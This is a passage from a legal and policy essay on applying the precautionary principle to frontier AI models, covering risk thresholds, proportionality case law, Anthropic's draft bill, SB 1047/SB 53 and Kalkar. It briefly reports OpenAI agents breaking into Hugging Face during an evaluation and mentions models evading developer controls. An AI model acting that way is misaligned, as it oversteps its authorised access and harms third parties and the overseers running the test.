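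The immaturity of the science is a persuasive reason to doubt risk estimates, but a weaker reason to delay setting a limit. Better science could narrow the range of assessors' estimates, but it could never show that 1 in 100 million is acceptable and 1 in 1 million is not. Nuclear power is a helpful precedent. In 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the overall risk estimates in its Reactor Safety Study reliable. It adopted its safety goals seven years later, while the uncertainties were still large. Partly because of that uncertainty, it used the goals to guide its rules for the industry and did not require each plant to prove that it met them.

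A similar division of labor could work for AI. A public body would choose the tolerable probability for harms of a given size, and developers would work out which capabilities and safeguards would meet that limit. Suppose the limit for a million deaths is 1 in 100 million per year, and a developer estimates that its model would create a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of that harm without safeguards. The safeguards would then have to stop all but 1 in 10,000 of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. To show that with 95 percent confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 independent and realistic tests without a failure, and more for a safety margin.

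The developer and the regulator could dispute both the 1 in 10,000 estimate and whether the tests were realistic. But they would be arguing about evidence, and a company that wanted a looser limit would have to ask for it in public.

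## Choosing precautions that are proportionate

A developer whose model is too dangerous to release as planned can test it further, limit who uses it, release it later, keep its weights private or stop training. In the EU, a regulator can impose one of these precautions only if the measure is proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and balanced. All three are hard to establish for a harm that has never happened.

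### Where uncertainty disturbs the test

Suppose a regulator wants to delay the model in the running example for six months. The delay can prevent deaths only if something useful happens during it, such as a test that exposes a hidden danger. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that the model is dangerous, with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a million deaths, and a 99 percent chance that it is harmless. This averages out to the assessors' figure of 1 in 100,000 per year. If the company would sell the model for two years, and the tests were certain to expose a dangerous one, the delay would prevent 20 expected deaths. Tests that worked half the time would prevent 10, and tests that could not distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one would prevent almost none. Nobody can measure how good the tests are by checking them against past catastrophes.

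The company might offer a milder precaution, such as selling only to 1,000 vetted hospitals and laboratories while the tests continue. To decide whether this would protect the public equally well, the regulator would need to know how often vetting fails and what a bad customer could do before anyone noticed. When neither side knows, the outcome usually depends on who bears the burden of proof. The company will probably fail if it has to show that vetting is as safe as a delay, but the regulator may have to drop the delay if it has to show that vetting is less safe.

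The balancing step compares a precaution's burden with its benefit. At $10 million a life, preventing 20 deaths is worth $200 million. But across the assessors' full range of estimates, preventing the expected deaths from two years of sales would be worth anywhere from $2 million to $20 billion, so a delay that costs $300 million could be worth far more or far less than it costs.

EU courts mostly avoid weighing severity against probability themselves. In *Fedesa*, a 1990 case about a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming, the Court of Justice held that it would strike down such a measure only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate". This is hard to show when nobody knows how large the danger is. Uncertainty therefore tends to help an authority defend its measure in court, but it doesn't help the authority choose the right one.

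### The Commission's conditions

The European Commission's Communication of 2000 was meant to make such choices more orderly. Before acting, authorities should identify the possible harm, evaluate the science as fully as they can, and assess how uncertain the result is. They should also weigh costs, review their measures, treat similar cases alike, and be consistent with measures in comparable fields where the data are better.

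A measure should also be proportionate to the "chosen level of protection". Regulators need to choose that level before they can apply this test, which is another reason to set limits publicly. If they decide to tolerate no more than a 1 in 100 million chance of a million deaths, for example, they can ask which measures would achieve that. The Communication says that a total ban may be disproportionate but is sometimes the only possible response. Its milder options include reducing people's exposure, tightening controls and setting provisional limits.

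Precautionary measures are provisional. They should last as long as the science is incomplete and the risk is too high for society to accept, so their end date should depend on the evidence. In *Gowan*, a 2010 case about the fungicide fenarimol, the Court of Justice upheld an authorization that covered only some crops and lasted only 18 months. Scientists suspected that the fungicide disrupted hormones, and international work on testing for that effect was unfinished.

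A six-month delay in releasing an AI model can serve as a provisional measure if the company uses the time to answer a specific question and the regulator can shorten or extend the delay once it has the answer. But unlike a banned fungicide, which laboratories can still study, a model that nobody may use produces no evidence about how people would misuse it. Limited access may therefore be better, because it reduces exposure and still produces some of that evidence.

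### Health before money

In 2000 the European Commission ordered member states to withdraw their authorizations for several appetite suppressants related to amphetamine. Artegodan and other manufacturers sued. In its 2002 judgment (case T-74/00), the EU's General Court described the precautionary principle as putting the protection of health, safety and the environment before economic interests. An authority could withdraw a medicine only if solid and convincing evidence raised reasonable doubts about the medicine's safety or effectiveness, but the evidence did not have to settle the question.

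The manufacturers still won, because the court held that the Commission had no power to make the decision and had given inadequate reasons for it. The Commission had reviewed the same drugs in 1996 and left them on the market. Since then, no new data about the drugs had appeared, and experts had only changed the standard by which they judged whether a slimming drug worked. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2003 because the Commission lacked the power, and did not consider the lower court's other findings.

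Because health takes precedence, a company can't defeat a well-supported precaution simply by showing that it will lose a lot of money. This principle helps less when the precaution would itself lead to deaths, as delaying a medical model might, because health is then at stake either way. The reasoning about new data would protect a developer whose model had passed an assessment if the regulator later changed its mind without learning anything new. But new evidence about old AI models arrives often, and a better way of prompting a model or a successful attack on its safeguards would probably be enough to justify a different decision.

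Taken literally, putting health first could mean reducing every risk as far as possible, whatever the cost. The first draft of the AI Act used the phrase "as far as possible" for high-risk AI systems. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this requirement unworkable, because a company can always add one more safeguard. The European Commission had already tried a similar rule for medical devices and insisted that economic considerations had no place in it. The bodies that certify devices then reported that they no longer knew when companies could stop adding safeguards. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document, so the rule led companies to hide how they made their decisions.

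The final Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", and requires that the remaining risk be "acceptable". It still doesn't specify how much weight to give cost.

### When a cost is grossly disproportionate

British safety law takes the burden of a precaution into account but weights the comparison in favor of safety. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), part of an underground road had collapsed and killed a miner. The Board argued that supporting all its roads would cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith said the mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner could refuse the precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the sacrifice far outweighing the risk. The Board lost because it had not shown this.

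Later legislation extended the test to nearly all British workplaces and kept the burden of proof on the employer. The European Commission complained that this held employers to a lower standard than EU rules required, but the Court of Justice rejected the complaint in 2007. The UK's Health and Safety Executive has never adopted a formula for gross disproportion. Its nuclear inspectors have used figures presented to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station as a starting point. Under those figures, a precaution could cost up to three times its benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public before the cost was grossly disproportionate.

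At $10 million a life, a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of a million deaths is valued at $100 million a year. Suppose a precaution would halve that risk but cost $200 million a year. It would fail a plain cost-benefit test, because its cost is four times its $50 million benefit. A regulator that applied a factor of three, requiring precautions that cost up to three times their benefit, would let the developer refuse it, while one that applied a factor of ten would require it.

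| Costs may exceed benefits by a factor of | Most the developer must pay to halve the risk | Lowest yearly probability at which it must pay $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain cost-benefit test) | $50 million | 1 in 25,000 |
| 2 | $100 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 3 | $150 million | 1 in 75,000 |
| 10 | $500 million | 1 in 250,000 |

Replacing the plain test with a disproportion factor of ten reduces the lowest probability that justifies the precaution by a factor of ten, but the assessors' estimates, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, differ by a factor of 10,000. The gross disproportion test favors safety in close cases, but it still requires an estimate of the probability. At 1 in 10 million, the precaution would cost 400 times its benefit, and no British inspector would demand it.

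The extra weight allows for errors in the estimate and for losses that are hard to price. It also reflects that the people at risk often gain little from the activity. The strongest argument against it is that money can usually save more lives elsewhere. The precaution in the example would save five expected lives a year at $40 million each, while the same money would save 20 at $10 million each. This objection matters less if the company would otherwise have kept the money as profit, but it matters a great deal if the money comes out of a fixed safety budget, so a developer should fund its cheapest ways of saving lives first.

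### From more testing to no training

The same questions apply to every precaution a developer might take.

| Precaution | When it reduces the danger | Main cost | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | A bad result would change the decision | Staff, computing power and some time | Yes |
| Restricted access | The company can tell safe users from dangerous ones | Ordinary users wait or go elsewhere | Yes |
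| Delayed release | Testers or defenders can use the time | Everyone loses the benefits for a while | Mostly, but lost time is gone |
| No release of weights | No equally dangerous model is available to download | Researchers and small companies depend on the developer | Yes, by releasing them later |
| Halted training | The danger could arise before release | The company loses the new model's benefits and perhaps its lead | Yes, although rivals may have moved ahead |

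More testing is the easiest precaution to justify because it costs less than a delay and its results improve later decisions. But testing adds no safety if the company intends to release its model whatever the results, so a regulator should ask the company before testing begins which results would stop the release.

Restricted access works best when the people who benefit most are easy to identify. Hospitals and vaccine laboratories, for example, have known addresses and licenses, and they have reputations to protect. Restricted access works less well for a general coding assistant, whose users include millions of strangers. The Code's examples of safeguards include opening access in stages, starting with vetted users. If the early stages go badly, the company can stop before many people have used the model.

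The case for keeping weights private is strong when a model is both dangerous and new, because a developer that waits a year can still publish the weights, but no one can take them back after publication. The precaution loses most of its value if people can already download a rival model with the same abilities, and the burden on independent researchers is then hard to justify.

Halting training is the most burdensome measure, and it would be hard to justify for a danger that begins only at public release. But some dangers begin earlier. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation, so a rule about public releases would not have stopped them. Thieves can also steal a model before its release. A short halt to improve security may then be proportionate even where a permanent one would not be. Anthropic, for example, postponed the training of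 its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the delay (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### What precaution costs

The deaths a precaution may prevent are hard to see, and so are many of the harms it causes. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain but not in the United States, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Patients who died without it could not have known that a drug might have saved them. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use. A regulator who counted only the lives lost to delay would have missed these injuries.

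In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, which gives him a personal reason to consider the harm of delay. He also calls building AI too fast "reckless".

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the six-month delay would also postpone by six months a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year. The delay would then lead to 50 expected deaths, more than the 20 lives it could save. That calculation assumes the treatment has to wait for this model. In practice, clinical trials often take years, other models can be used for some of the research, and the company could give medical researchers early access. If those facts cut the expected deaths by nine tenths, to 5, the delay would again look worthwhile.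 A developer that cites medical benefits should therefore explain what the delay would hold up and why nothing else could take the model's place.

Precautions can also slow defenders. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the companies that repair them and the criminals who exploit them. The best policy may be to give defenders the model first, with enough time to install repairs before others get it. If criminals already have a comparable model, keeping the new one from defenders makes the public less safe.

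A careful company can also lose customers to a careless one. Suppose it withholds its model, and 60 percent of the dangerous users move to a rival whose safeguards let through twice as many attacks. The total danger rises by 20 percent. A precaution that fails when one company takes it alone may work if every company has to take it. Amodei, as quoted by Stanton, argues similarly for legislation, writing that "the defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk. But governments can't bind every foreign developer in the same way. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips, so that a slower pace at home does not let China take the lead. That may gain time, but a regulator estimating the benefits of a delay should not assume that it will work.

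The cost of complying with safety rules can also reduce competition. If every company must spend $50 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.1% for one with $50 billion. A market with fewer companies may be easier to supervise, but customers pay more and one company's mistake affects more people. Exempting small companies reduces the harm to competition, but the rules then don't cover a small company with a dangerous model.

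### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein used costs like these to argue that strong precaution forbids every option. If a government must stop any activity that might cause serious harm, it has to forbid releasing the model, because someone might use it to make a pathogen. It also has to forbid delaying the release, because patients might die waiting for a treatment. And it has to forbid restricting access, because dangerous users might move to a worse model.

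Sunstein also explained that strong precaution nevertheless seems to provide clear guidance because people concentrate on some dangers and overlook others. They notice vivid dangers more than dull ones, and they mind losses more than missed gains. An engineered epidemic is easier to picture than the deaths of patients during a delay, which are spread across thousands of hospitals. On this view, people who apply the principle have already decided, perhaps without noticing, which harms count.

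The weak version avoids the objection because it only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for waiting, but it also gives less guidance. The philosopher Daniel Steel offered a more ambitious reply in 2014, requiring that a precautionary rule not forbid the precaution it recommends. If a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths is enough to forbid releasing a model, then an equally well-supported chance that withholding it would cause a million deaths is enough to forbid withholding it. The solution is to require better evidence or a graver harm until the rule forbids only one of the two. Sometimes no requirement achieves this, and the rule then gives no answer.

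Steel's reply works best when the evidence is much stronger on one side. For example, tests might show that a model can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a pathogen, while the only evidence of its medical benefits is a marketing document. A rule that requires test results as evidence of harm would then prohibit releasing the model but not delaying its release.

Another reply is that keeping options open is valuable, as Sunstein himself accepts. Waiting still has drawbacks, but on this view his objection applies most strongly to permanent bans, and much less to a short delay that ends when a test succeeds.

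Together, the replies bring strong precaution closer to the Commission's 2000 version, which includes a threshold of evidence, regular review, and consideration of the disadvantages of both acting and not acting. Sunstein's critics can still make the important claim that a severe and irreversible harm deserves action before the evidence is complete, but they have given up the idea that this determines which action to take.

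### Two proposals for blocking a model

In the autumn of 2026, two American proposals from Anthropic differed widely on when a government may act. The first was a draft bill that the company had been circulating to members of Congress and that Politico published in October. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government seek to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

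Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). A court could halt a model for 45 days (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026).

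The draft gives the judge an unbalanced list of things to consider. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model alone. The judge would not overlook that harm entirely, having already had to find a catastrophic risk. But the Commission's Communication asks authorities to examine the costs of action and inaction together, and listing only one of them could lead a judge to undervalue the other.

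The draft is also narrower than the policy it came from. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a range of ways to block or deter models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with their safeguards working. Imminence affected only how quickly the government could act. If a catastrophe was imminent, the government might act provisionally, but it would lose that power after a set period unless a court agreed. The October draft made imminence a condition for blocking a model at all.

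Anthropic defended its draft bill but accepted that parts of it needed work. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the company wanted courts to act quickly in emergencies but also wanted to guard a substantial power against abuse. He added that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects his comparison with workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz argues that AI mistakes may be permanent, so the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it in court afterwards.

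Mowshowitz's order makes sense if a wrongful block costs a company a few weeks of revenue and a wrongful release could kill a million people. It makes less sense if officials can use the power to punish a company they dislike. A fixed deadline would limit both dangers. For example, the government could block a model for ten days on its own authority, but would then need a judge's approval to extend the block.

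Amodei's plan of November 30 goes much further than the draft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes laws on risk assessment, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the pace of the whole industry. The government could block any release, internal training or internal use that presented an "unacceptable risk to the public". According to the passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), federal law would mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits.

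| | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's November plan |
|---|---|---|
| Danger required | "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Who decides | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The government, through a "well-defined administrative process" |
| What it can block | A model's release or use | Releases, and also internal training and use |
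| State laws | Overrides laws such as California's SB 53 | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

A bill and an essay are not quite comparable, because Amodei could leave "unacceptable" undefined, while a legislature would have to decide whether it covers a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths. Cimino also pointed out that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. Even so, "unacceptable risk" allows a regulator to weigh severity against probability, and the draft's wording makes that very difficult.

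### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its rules to serve itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already objected to Amodei's September proposal, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public.

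Under the June framework behind the draft bill, the duties apply only to companies that train very large models and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. Most newcomers would therefore not pay the costs of compliance until they were already large. A Chinese commentary, 陈 (2026), *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, objects that established companies could adapt most cheaply, while newcomers would have to pay a great deal to enter the market, but it counts only five companies that would meet the thresholds.

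Safety advocates accused Anthropic of protecting itself from the government in its leaked AI safety bill. Hashim thinks the draft reads like the work of a company that the executive branch has treated capriciously. Evaluators under the draft would need no license and could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least demanding audit. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would set standards for evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company promised to revise the draft after the criticism.

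A company's motives are a reason to read its proposals closely, but they don't show whether a particular rule is proportionate. Asking who would bear the burden is more useful. A waiting period before a new model can be used to help build its successor would fall most heavily on the company with the best model, which at present may well be Anthropic, but a limit on the pace of the whole industry could preserve the leader's position. A legislature could adopt the waiting period without the industry-wide limit and let an independent body set the details.

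### Whether "imminent" leaves room for precaution

The draft's requirement that harm be imminent would exclude most of the cases for which lawyers developed the precautionary principle. If "imminent" means harm will probably happen soon, even the assessors' highest estimate falls far short. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a million deaths would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, but the catastrophe would almost certainly not happen in any given year. The government could know all this and still be unable to block the model. According to the Chinese commentary, no AI incident disclosed so far would have met the draft's conditions.

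International law offers little help. In 1997 the International Court of Justice considered Hungary's decision to abandon a system of dams on the Danube for fear of environmental damage. The court accepted that a distant danger can be imminent, but only if it is already clear that it is certain and inevitable, and it found Hungary's fears too uncertain.

American law on hazardous waste is more generous, allowing courts to act against an "imminent and substantial endangerment". In 2006 a federal appeals court applied this to mercury in a river in Maine. The judges explained that the threat has to be near, but the harm may come much later. A chemical released today that may cause cancer in 20 years is a present threat. By that reasoning, publishing a dangerous model's weights could create an imminent threat even if no attacker could use them for years. The word "endangerment" supports this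 reading because it refers to the threat itself, whereas the draft bill refers to a risk of causing deaths or damage.

Workplace safety law, which Cimino offered as a comparison, has a definition of imminent danger that would suit AI better. American inspectors can ask a court to stop a danger that could reasonably be expected to kill someone immediately, or before the ordinary procedures could remove it. Whether a danger counts as imminent therefore depends on how fast those procedures work. A six-month investigation of a model, for example, would come too late if the company planned to publish the model's weights next week.

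Congress could write that idea into the bill by treating a risk as imminent when waiting for the ordinary procedure would remove the last good chance to prevent the harm. The bill would also have to state that the harm need not be likely, since judges might otherwise take "imminent" to mean "probable". The evidence would still have to be more than conjecture, as in *Pfizer*. A judge could then stop a company from publishing the weights of a model that had helped novices make a pathogen in tests, even if nobody was known to be planning an attack.

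## Making the duty clear enough to follow and enforce

"Imminent" is one of many words in AI law that a company and a regulator could read differently. Such words are hard to avoid, because a precautionary duty has to cover harms that nobody has described yet. A legislature listing the dangers of AI agents in 2024 would probably have missed the coordinated break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026. A duty to assess "reasonably foreseeable" harm can cover the next such surprise without an amendment.

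Detailed rules can also make a scientific mistake permanent. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) recalls EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets, which were meant to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned this approach, because catching the largest fish removes the ones most likely to produce large offspring.

### Two careful readings

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have the model in the running example, with its estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 per year. Both have signed the Code, do business in California, and want to obey the law.

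| Term | Where it appears | Alder's reading | Birch's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "State of the art" | The Code, on methods of assessment | The best published method | The best method any leading developer is known to use |
| "Appropriate" | The Code, on safety margins | Triple the estimate, because earlier estimates were wrong by about that much | Multiply it by 100, because competent teams can differ by that much |
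| "Acceptable" | The Code, on the decision to proceed | Below 1 in 10,000 per year | Below 1 in a million per year |
| "Material" | California's SB 53, on catastrophic risk | Large enough to change the decision to release | Large enough that the public would want to know |

With its margin, Alder treats the risk as 3 in 100,000, which is below its limit, and releases the model. Birch treats the same risk as 1 in 1,000 and holds the model back. It would do so even under Alder's limit, so different readings of "appropriate" are enough to reverse the decision. In California, Alder could leave the risk out of its published summary as immaterial, while Birch would include it. Both companies can give sensible reasons for their decisions, and neither can tell from the text of the law who is right.

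### Who supplies the missing content

Carey argues that the term "systemic risk" turns the uncertainty about AI into a legal category without reducing it. In finance, the term describes something regulators have seen, such as one bank's failure bringing down others, but in the AI Act it covers harms that researchers are still trying to describe. The Act ties the term to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so its meaning changes whenever somebody builds a better one. An annex lists other signs of systemic risk, including the model's size and number of users, but does not explain how to weigh them. Carey borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's criticism that empty formulas leave every decision open while giving the impression that something is happening.

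More than a thousand interested parties, including the developers it would apply to, joined the consultation on the Code. Carey expects companies to favor risks they can measure, and notes that one draft moved risks to fundamental rights from the list that developers must assess to a list they should consider. He was writing about drafts, and the final Code requires signatories to assess four risks, so they can't exclude biological weapons. His criticism still applies to how much risk is acceptable, which each company decides for itself, though he does not conclude that these models should go unregulated.

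Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, calls the companies' power "quasi-regulatory" because they make choices that EU law normally reserves for legislatures and public authorities. In *Meroni*, a 1958 case about charges on scrap metal, the Court of Justice held that EU institutions may delegate clearly defined tasks to private bodies, but not wide discretion. Palumbo asks whether systemic risk management exceeds that limit and leaves the answer to further research. A legal challenge might well fail, because a developer that assesses its own model is not setting charges for other companies, and the Commission can overrule it.

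### Choosing the method that gives a low score

Vague wording makes a duty harder for honest companies to follow and lets dishonest ones exploit it. Gasiola and colleagues warn that "risk hacking" can affect what a company chooses to find out, as well as how it presents a figure. A company that estimates probability only from observed events has a reason to collect less data, because its estimate stays at zero until it records a harm.

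Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have identical models. Alder never checks whether its users are trying to make a pathogen, while Birch checks and finds 40 attempts. Birch's model now appears more dangerous, even though Birch is much better placed to stop an attack. A regulator that compared only the two models' risk scores would reward Alder for not checking.

Gasiola and colleagues mainly worry about companies that classify their own AI systems, since a low score can free a system from most of the Act's requirements. They suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would also suit the most capable models. A regulator could ask for the chance of harm per conversation, per year and over the model's expected life, with a best estimate and a cautious one for each.

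That would stop a company from reporting only its most favorable number, but the company could still base all its numbers on the same thin data. The regulator should therefore also ask what the company looked for and how thoroughly it looked.

### Fines under an open standard

Legal certainty matters more for punishment than for correction. If the AI Office orders Alder to use a larger safety margin, Alder learns what the law requires and can comply. But if the AI Office fines Alder for last year's margin, Alder learns what the law required too late to avoid the fine.

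Courts do not require rules to be perfectly clear, even when they punish people for breaking them. In *Cantoni* (1996), a French supermarket manager convicted of selling medicines without a license complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint, partly because people who run a business can take legal advice and should be careful about the risks of what they do. Companies that train the most capable models can afford lawyers. The European Commission has also, for decades, fined companies for "abuse" of a dominant market position, a term that the EU treaties illustrate but do not define.

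But a lawyer advising on "abuse" can read decades of decisions, and nothing comparable exists on the "appropriate" safety margin for an AI model, so the first company the Commission fines will have had little warning. In 2012 the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a regulator's action against two television networks over brief swearing and nudity, including a fine of about $1.24 million, because the regulator had tightened its policy only after the broadcasts.

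The AI Act offers a partial solution because Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, as well as for breaking the main duties. The Commission could use the open standard to issue orders, and fine companies that disobey them or act indefensibly, such as by releasing a model without any testing.

The drawback is that a company could risk a thin safety margin, knowing that the worst likely response was an order to do better. If it had already published the model's weights, the order would come too late to help. The Commission would therefore need to keep the threat of an immediate fine for irreversible releases, and should publish what it expects of developers before any such release.

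### The Kalkar reactor

The best legal defense of open wording comes from a German case about a nuclear reactor. In December 1972, German authorities granted a first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. According to the University of Texas School of Law's *Kalkar Case 1*, the Atomic Energy Act allowed a license only if the applicant took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The act did not list the precautions. According to Quimbee's *Kalkar Case I*, a farm owner challenged the permit.

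The administrative court that heard the challenge thought the legislature had left too much open and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978) records the argument that the licensing section violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law to the extent that it allowed fast breeder reactors.

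The Constitutional Court upheld the section in August 1978. It reasoned that a fixed list of safety measures would fall behind the science and could then impede better protection. Because the act referred to current knowledge, the operator's duty grew as scientists learned more. If a precaution was scientifically necessary but engineers could not yet build it, the authorities had to refuse the license.

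The court also reasoned that a nuclear accident would be so severe that even a slight probability of one triggered the state's duty to protect people. But a legislature that demanded absolute safety would have to ban almost every technology, because human knowledge has limits. Once the authorities had excluded harm as far as practical reason allowed, citizens had to bear the residual risk. The million-death case would probably not count as residual risk, because a harm whose probability might be 1 in 1,000 per year has not been practically excluded.

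*Kalkar* counters the claim that a precautionary law must list its precautions, but it supports the AI Act less strongly for two reasons. First, German authorities applied the nuclear standard before the reactor could run, so the operator learned through licensing what the standard required. An AI developer has to interpret the standard itself and may hear from the regulator only after release. Second, nuclear engineers agreed on much of the underlying physics, while the experts in Jackson and colleagues' workshop could not agree on the state of the art in AI risk modeling, which makes "state of the art" a less clear instruction for AI developers.

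The ruling also left parliament free to change how much risk it would accept. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany set the end of 2022 as the deadline for closing its last reactor. Kersten (2012) asked whether an exit that took another decade really ended the residual nuclear risk. The Kalkar reactor was finished in 1985 but never started up.

### "Reasonable care" in California

California had its own dispute over open-ended wording in 2024, about a bill called SB 1047. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025).

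An earlier version of California's AI safety bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe enough. Researchers at Caltech objected that nobody could guarantee the safety of every possible use, although the bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or even practical certainty. The final version instead required "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) concluded that the change probably made the bill less rigorous about safety but more legally certain.

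*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* objected to the reasonable care standard because a developer can't know today what a future jury will consider reasonable. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is amended* called the compliance standards murky and predicted that a new state board's guidelines would become rules in practice. Accountable AI's *SB 1047* replied that AI safety has no bright lines even for developers who are doing their best, and that reasonable care gives them the flexibility they need. They would not have to guarantee safety or take every conceivable precaution.

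The long history of reasonable care gives developers less guidance on catastrophes than it seems to. Drivers know roughly what the standard requires because courts have decided countless cases about car crashes. A disaster that killed a million people would not produce a series of cases for developers to learn from. Brookings also reported a late amendment, requested by Anthropic, under which the attorney general could sue only if critical harm had occurred or was imminent. That would have removed the best chance to set precedents from smaller failures before a catastrophe. Letting the state also sue over careless testing that hurt nobody would have made the standard clearer.

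Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the passages of his veto message that the committee quotes, he objected to the clearest part of the bill, its focus on the largest and most expensive models, and not to "reasonable care". He warned that this focus could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

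SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, replaced the duty of care with published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum calls it a pared-down successor that omits several of SB 1047's most disputed provisions, including the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely. SB 53 still uses a computing threshold.

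SB 53 is easier to comply with because a company writes many of its own rules. But if Alder's framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, the state has to prove that Alder broke a vague promise. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless reports an emerging consensus around published frameworks, so other governments will probably face the same choice.

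### What each remedy would miss

Legislators and regulators can make an open duty clearer in several ways. Each involves drawing a line, and a catastrophe can fall just outside it.

| Remedy | What it gains | What it loses | Just outside the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold, such as 10^25 operations | A company can check it before training | It measures effort instead of danger | A biological model trained with a tenth as much computation |
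| Harm threshold, such as 50 deaths | It excludes minor harms | It requires an estimate of severity | An attack that would probably kill 45 people |
| Code or harmonised standard | Experts can add detail | Developers help to write their own rules | A crash caused by many similar models at once |
| Safe harbor | A company that takes the listed steps can't be fined | The company has less reason to look further | An attack that the listed tests don't cover |
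| Regulator guidance | Officials can change it quickly | It isn't binding, but companies may treat it as law | A kind of model that the guidance leaves out |
| Independent audit | Somebody outside the company checks its work | The auditor may use the company's own criteria | A danger missing from the company's framework |

ESM3, a family of AI models that design proteins, is already a real test case for the computing threshold. Anyone can download a small version. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps toward a biological attack easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They relied on the model's documentation and did not test the model, and other researchers doubt that such tools add much to the real danger. A catastrophe may therefore be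 very unlikely, but it is the kind of harm the AI Act was meant to cover.

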